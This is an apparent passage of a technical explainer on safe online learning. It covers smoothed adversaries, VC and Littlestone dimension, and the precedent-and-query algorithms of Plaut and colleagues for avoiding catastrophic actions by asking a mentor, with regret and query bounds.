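This defeats the halving adversary. After seven halvings, the interval of possible cut-offs covers less than 1% of the line, and an adversary with σ = 0.01 can no longer be sure of hitting it. Once the interval shrinks to 0.01% of the line, an input lands there with probability at most 1%.

Plaut and colleagues credit Spielman and Teng with smoothed analysis, and Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty with proving that finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret on smoothed inputs. It is enough because a short list of rules can approximate the whole class. If the VC dimension is d, there is a list of at most (41/ε)^d rules such that every rule in the class agrees with one on the list except on a region of probability ε under the base distribution. For thresholds, the list can consist of evenly spaced cut-offs.

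An adversary with full control can make such a list useless by sending every input into the gap between the true cut-off and the nearest one on the list. A smoothed input lands in that gap with probability at most ε/σ. With ε = 1/T, the expected number of such inputs over T rounds is at most 1/σ, however large T is. For σ = 0.01, this bound is 100.

The learner still has to find a good rule on the list, and it makes on the order of d·log T mistakes in doing so. If it sees every label, it therefore makes on the order of d·log T + 1/σ mistakes in total. A class with finite Littlestone dimension d needs no smoothing, because Littlestone's algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

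*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) studies more generally which limits on the adversary's distributions make every class with finite VC dimension learnable. Its definition of learnability requires a regret bound that holds after a number of rounds fixed in advance. Without that requirement, finite VC dimension would not be necessary for learnability, since every countable class has a learner whose average regret tends to zero on any sequence.

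### Acting only on a precedent

A logarithmic number of mistakes is still too many if each can be fatal. The learner therefore combines two methods, one that limits how many mistakes it makes and another that limits the harm from each. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, has the simpler version. Plaut and colleagues start from any standard learner that would do well if it saw every label. They also choose an expected number of scheduled queries, k, and a distance, ε. In each round:

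1. The standard learner proposes an action.
2. The combined learner looks through its recorded answers for a precedent, meaning an earlier input within distance ε for which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.
4. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action.
5. With probability k/T, whether or not it found a precedent, it makes a scheduled query and passes the answer to the standard learner. The standard learner sees no other labels.

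The precedent has to match the proposed action. Suppose the learner is about to let a 30.1-tonne truck cross the bridge, and the engineer earlier stopped a 30-tonne truck. The weights are very close, but the earlier answer gives no reason to think that crossing is safe, so the learner asks the engineer.

Locality limits the harm. If a precedent exists, the mentor chose the proposed action at a point at most ε away, so the action adds a risk of at most L·ε.

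The scheduled queries limit the number of mistakes. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, the standard learner makes at most d wrong proposals on the scheduled rounds, the only ones it learns from. Chance picks these rounds independently of the proposals, so a wrong proposal has probability k/T of falling on one. The expected number of wrong proposals in the whole run is then at most d·T/k, and the total added risk is at most

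L · ε · d · T / k.

The learner makes k scheduled queries on average. It also queries when it has no precedent for the proposal. The proposal is wrong on at most d·T/k of these unscheduled rounds on average. On the rest, the proposal is right, and any two inputs with the same correct action lie more than ε apart, because otherwise the earlier one would have been a precedent for the later one. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore has room for at most 1/ε + 1 such inputs per action.

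For a million rounds with d = 1 and L = 1, the bounds are as follows:

| Scheduled queries | Distance ε | Expected mistakes, at most | Total added risk, at most | Expected queries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,600 | 0.001 | 32 | 3.2% | 33,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.1% | 120,000 |

Neither method would be enough alone. Any of the 32 mistakes in the first row could be fatal without precedents. Precedents alone would keep every mistake small, but there could be a million of them, as with the fixed grid for thresholds, and at 0.1% each their risks could add up to 1,000.

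The original algorithm, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, follows the same plan with a standard learner called Hedge. Hedge keeps a weight for each rule on its list, follows a rule drawn at random according to the weights, and lowers the weights of any rules that a query shows were wrong. The later paper replaces this algorithm with a chain of reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The first goes from seeing every label to seeing only a random sample, and the second goes from there to avoiding catastrophe. An improvement in ordinary online learning therefore carries over automatically to avoiding catastrophe.

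Neither algorithm needs to know L or σ, but both need to know the class. With more than two actions, the learner can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. The bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### How fast the guarantees improve

The original paper defines regret as the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of survival, while the later paper uses the logarithm of their ratio, which is stricter. The two measures are almost equal when the mentor is nearly always safe and the learner is nearly as safe.

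Both papers also bound the plain sum of the learner's extra risks, so their rates can be compared. In the table, which omits constants, n is the input dimension and D is the greatest distance between two inputs. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension and the inputs are adversarial, 1/σ no longer appears.

| Paper | Sum of extra risks | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| *Avoiding Catastrophe* | T^(−1/(2n+1)) · (d·L/σ) · log T | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ)·log T + D^n) |
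| *Safe Learning* | T^(−1/(2n+2)) · L · (d·log T + 1/σ) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D^n) |

The later algorithm needs fewer queries, but its bound on risk falls slightly more slowly with the horizon. Its bound is also better when the adversary can aim precisely, because 1/σ is added to the dimension term instead of multiplying it. With d = 10, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the factor (d/σ)·log T in the original bound is about 13,800, and the corresponding factor in the later bound is about 240. The later bound for the logarithm of the ratio has an extra factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the smallest chance of surviving a round, over all actions and rounds.

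### What more dimensions cost

Both exponents for the number of queries approach 1 as n grows, so for large n the learner asks on nearly every round. For n = 1, the original algorithm makes on the order of T^(5/6) queries and the later one T^(3/4). For n = 10, these rise to T^(41/42) and T^(21/22). The next table converts these powers into shares of all rounds, again leaving out constants and other factors.

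| Dimensions | Paper | Queries in a million rounds | Queries in a trillion rounds | Rounds until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Avoiding Catastrophe* | 10% | 1% | 10^12 |
| 1 | *Safe Learning* | 3.2% | 0.1% | 10^8 |
| 10 | *Avoiding Catastrophe* | 72% | 52% | 10^84 |
| 10 | *Safe Learning* | 53% | 28% | 10^44 |

Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n, because the number of precedents needed to cover a space grows rapidly with its dimension. On the line from 0 to 1, fifty precedents are enough for every point to be within 0.01 of a precedent. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the same coverage takes more than 10^19.

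A learner that cannot collect that many precedents has to accept more distant ones. For n = 10 and a million rounds, the later paper's formula sets ε to about 0.28. If L = 1, one mistake made by relying on a precedent at that distance could carry a 28% risk.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to make locality true by describing inputs in more detail. Suppose the danger of a spot on an X-ray jumps at a width of 3 mm. Locality then fails if the learner measures only the width. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. But a better description usually has more features, and each additional feature makes precedents harder to find. Plaut and colleagues suggest that labelled examples collected before the run could supply much of the coverage that now has to come from queries.

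The algorithms are also hard to use in practice. The learner needs exact distances from its inputs to its precedents, though not the inputs' coordinates. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. For the original algorithm with d = 10, n = 1 and a million rounds, the bound on the length of Hedge's list is about 10^56 rules, far too many for any computer to store. The theorems show that safe learning is possible under these conditions, but they don't provide an efficient way to do it.

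The third reduction in *Safe Learning* extends the result to Markov decision processes, where each action affects what the learner meets next and some actions can't be undone. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, with each following its own path from the same starting distribution. If locality also holds for the rewards and for the effects of actions, this regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the sum of extra risks, so it is sublinear when that bound is subconstant.

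### Finite VC dimension with adversarial inputs

In the remaining case, the class has finite VC dimension, locality holds, and an adversary picks the inputs exactly. Plaut and colleagues list this case as unresolved, and their later paper covers only the same two cases. In June 2026, Plaut's website listed no later paper on the question, and nobody appears to have published an answer since.

The answer is yes for thresholds, a class with infinite Littlestone dimension. The bucket learner's proof covers every class on the line whose rules have a limited number of segments, but finite VC dimension does not guarantee such a limit. For example, reversing every threshold's labels on the same ten thousand thin strips leaves the VC dimension at 1, because reversing labels on a fixed set of inputs doesn't affect which sets the class shatters. But each rule now has thousands of segments, so the bucket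 learner's regret bound is thousands of times weaker.

In the plane, the bucket method fails even for a single straight boundary. Suppose the buckets are squares of side w and each can serve c rounds before it splits. A vertical boundary can cross 1/w squares just inside their left edges. In each of them, the adversary first lets the learner get an answer at the left edge, then sends c − 1 inputs at the right edge, where that answer is wrong. Each mistake can carry a risk of nearly L·w, so the total can reach about

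(1/w) · (c − 1) · L · w = L · (c − 1).

On the line, the boundary is a single point and crosses only one bucket, so the total is smaller by a factor of w, and narrower buckets reduce it. In the plane, narrower buckets don't help, because the boundary crosses more of them. A lower c would help, but c has to grow with the horizon, or the splits would lead to too many queries. The bucket method therefore fails in the plane, but a learner that used the fact that the boundary is straight might not, because it could infer many labels from a few answers.

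The case is open only for inputs of unlimited precision. If each of the two coordinates has 32 binary digits, there are 2^64 possible inputs. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so they can label these inputs in at most (e·2^64/3)³ ways. The Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of this number, rounded down, which is 191. Because it is finite, the precedent method works against any adversary. If the learner schedules queries on a tenth of the rounds, it makes at most 1,910 mistakes on average, however long the run, and a longer run lets it require closer precedents.

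Doubling the number of digits only doubles the bound on the Littlestone dimension. To escape the guarantee, the adversary needs inputs whose number of digits grows with the horizon, as in the halving game. On the line, the extra precision did not help the adversary under locality. Nobody has shown whether the same is true for every class with finite VC dimension.
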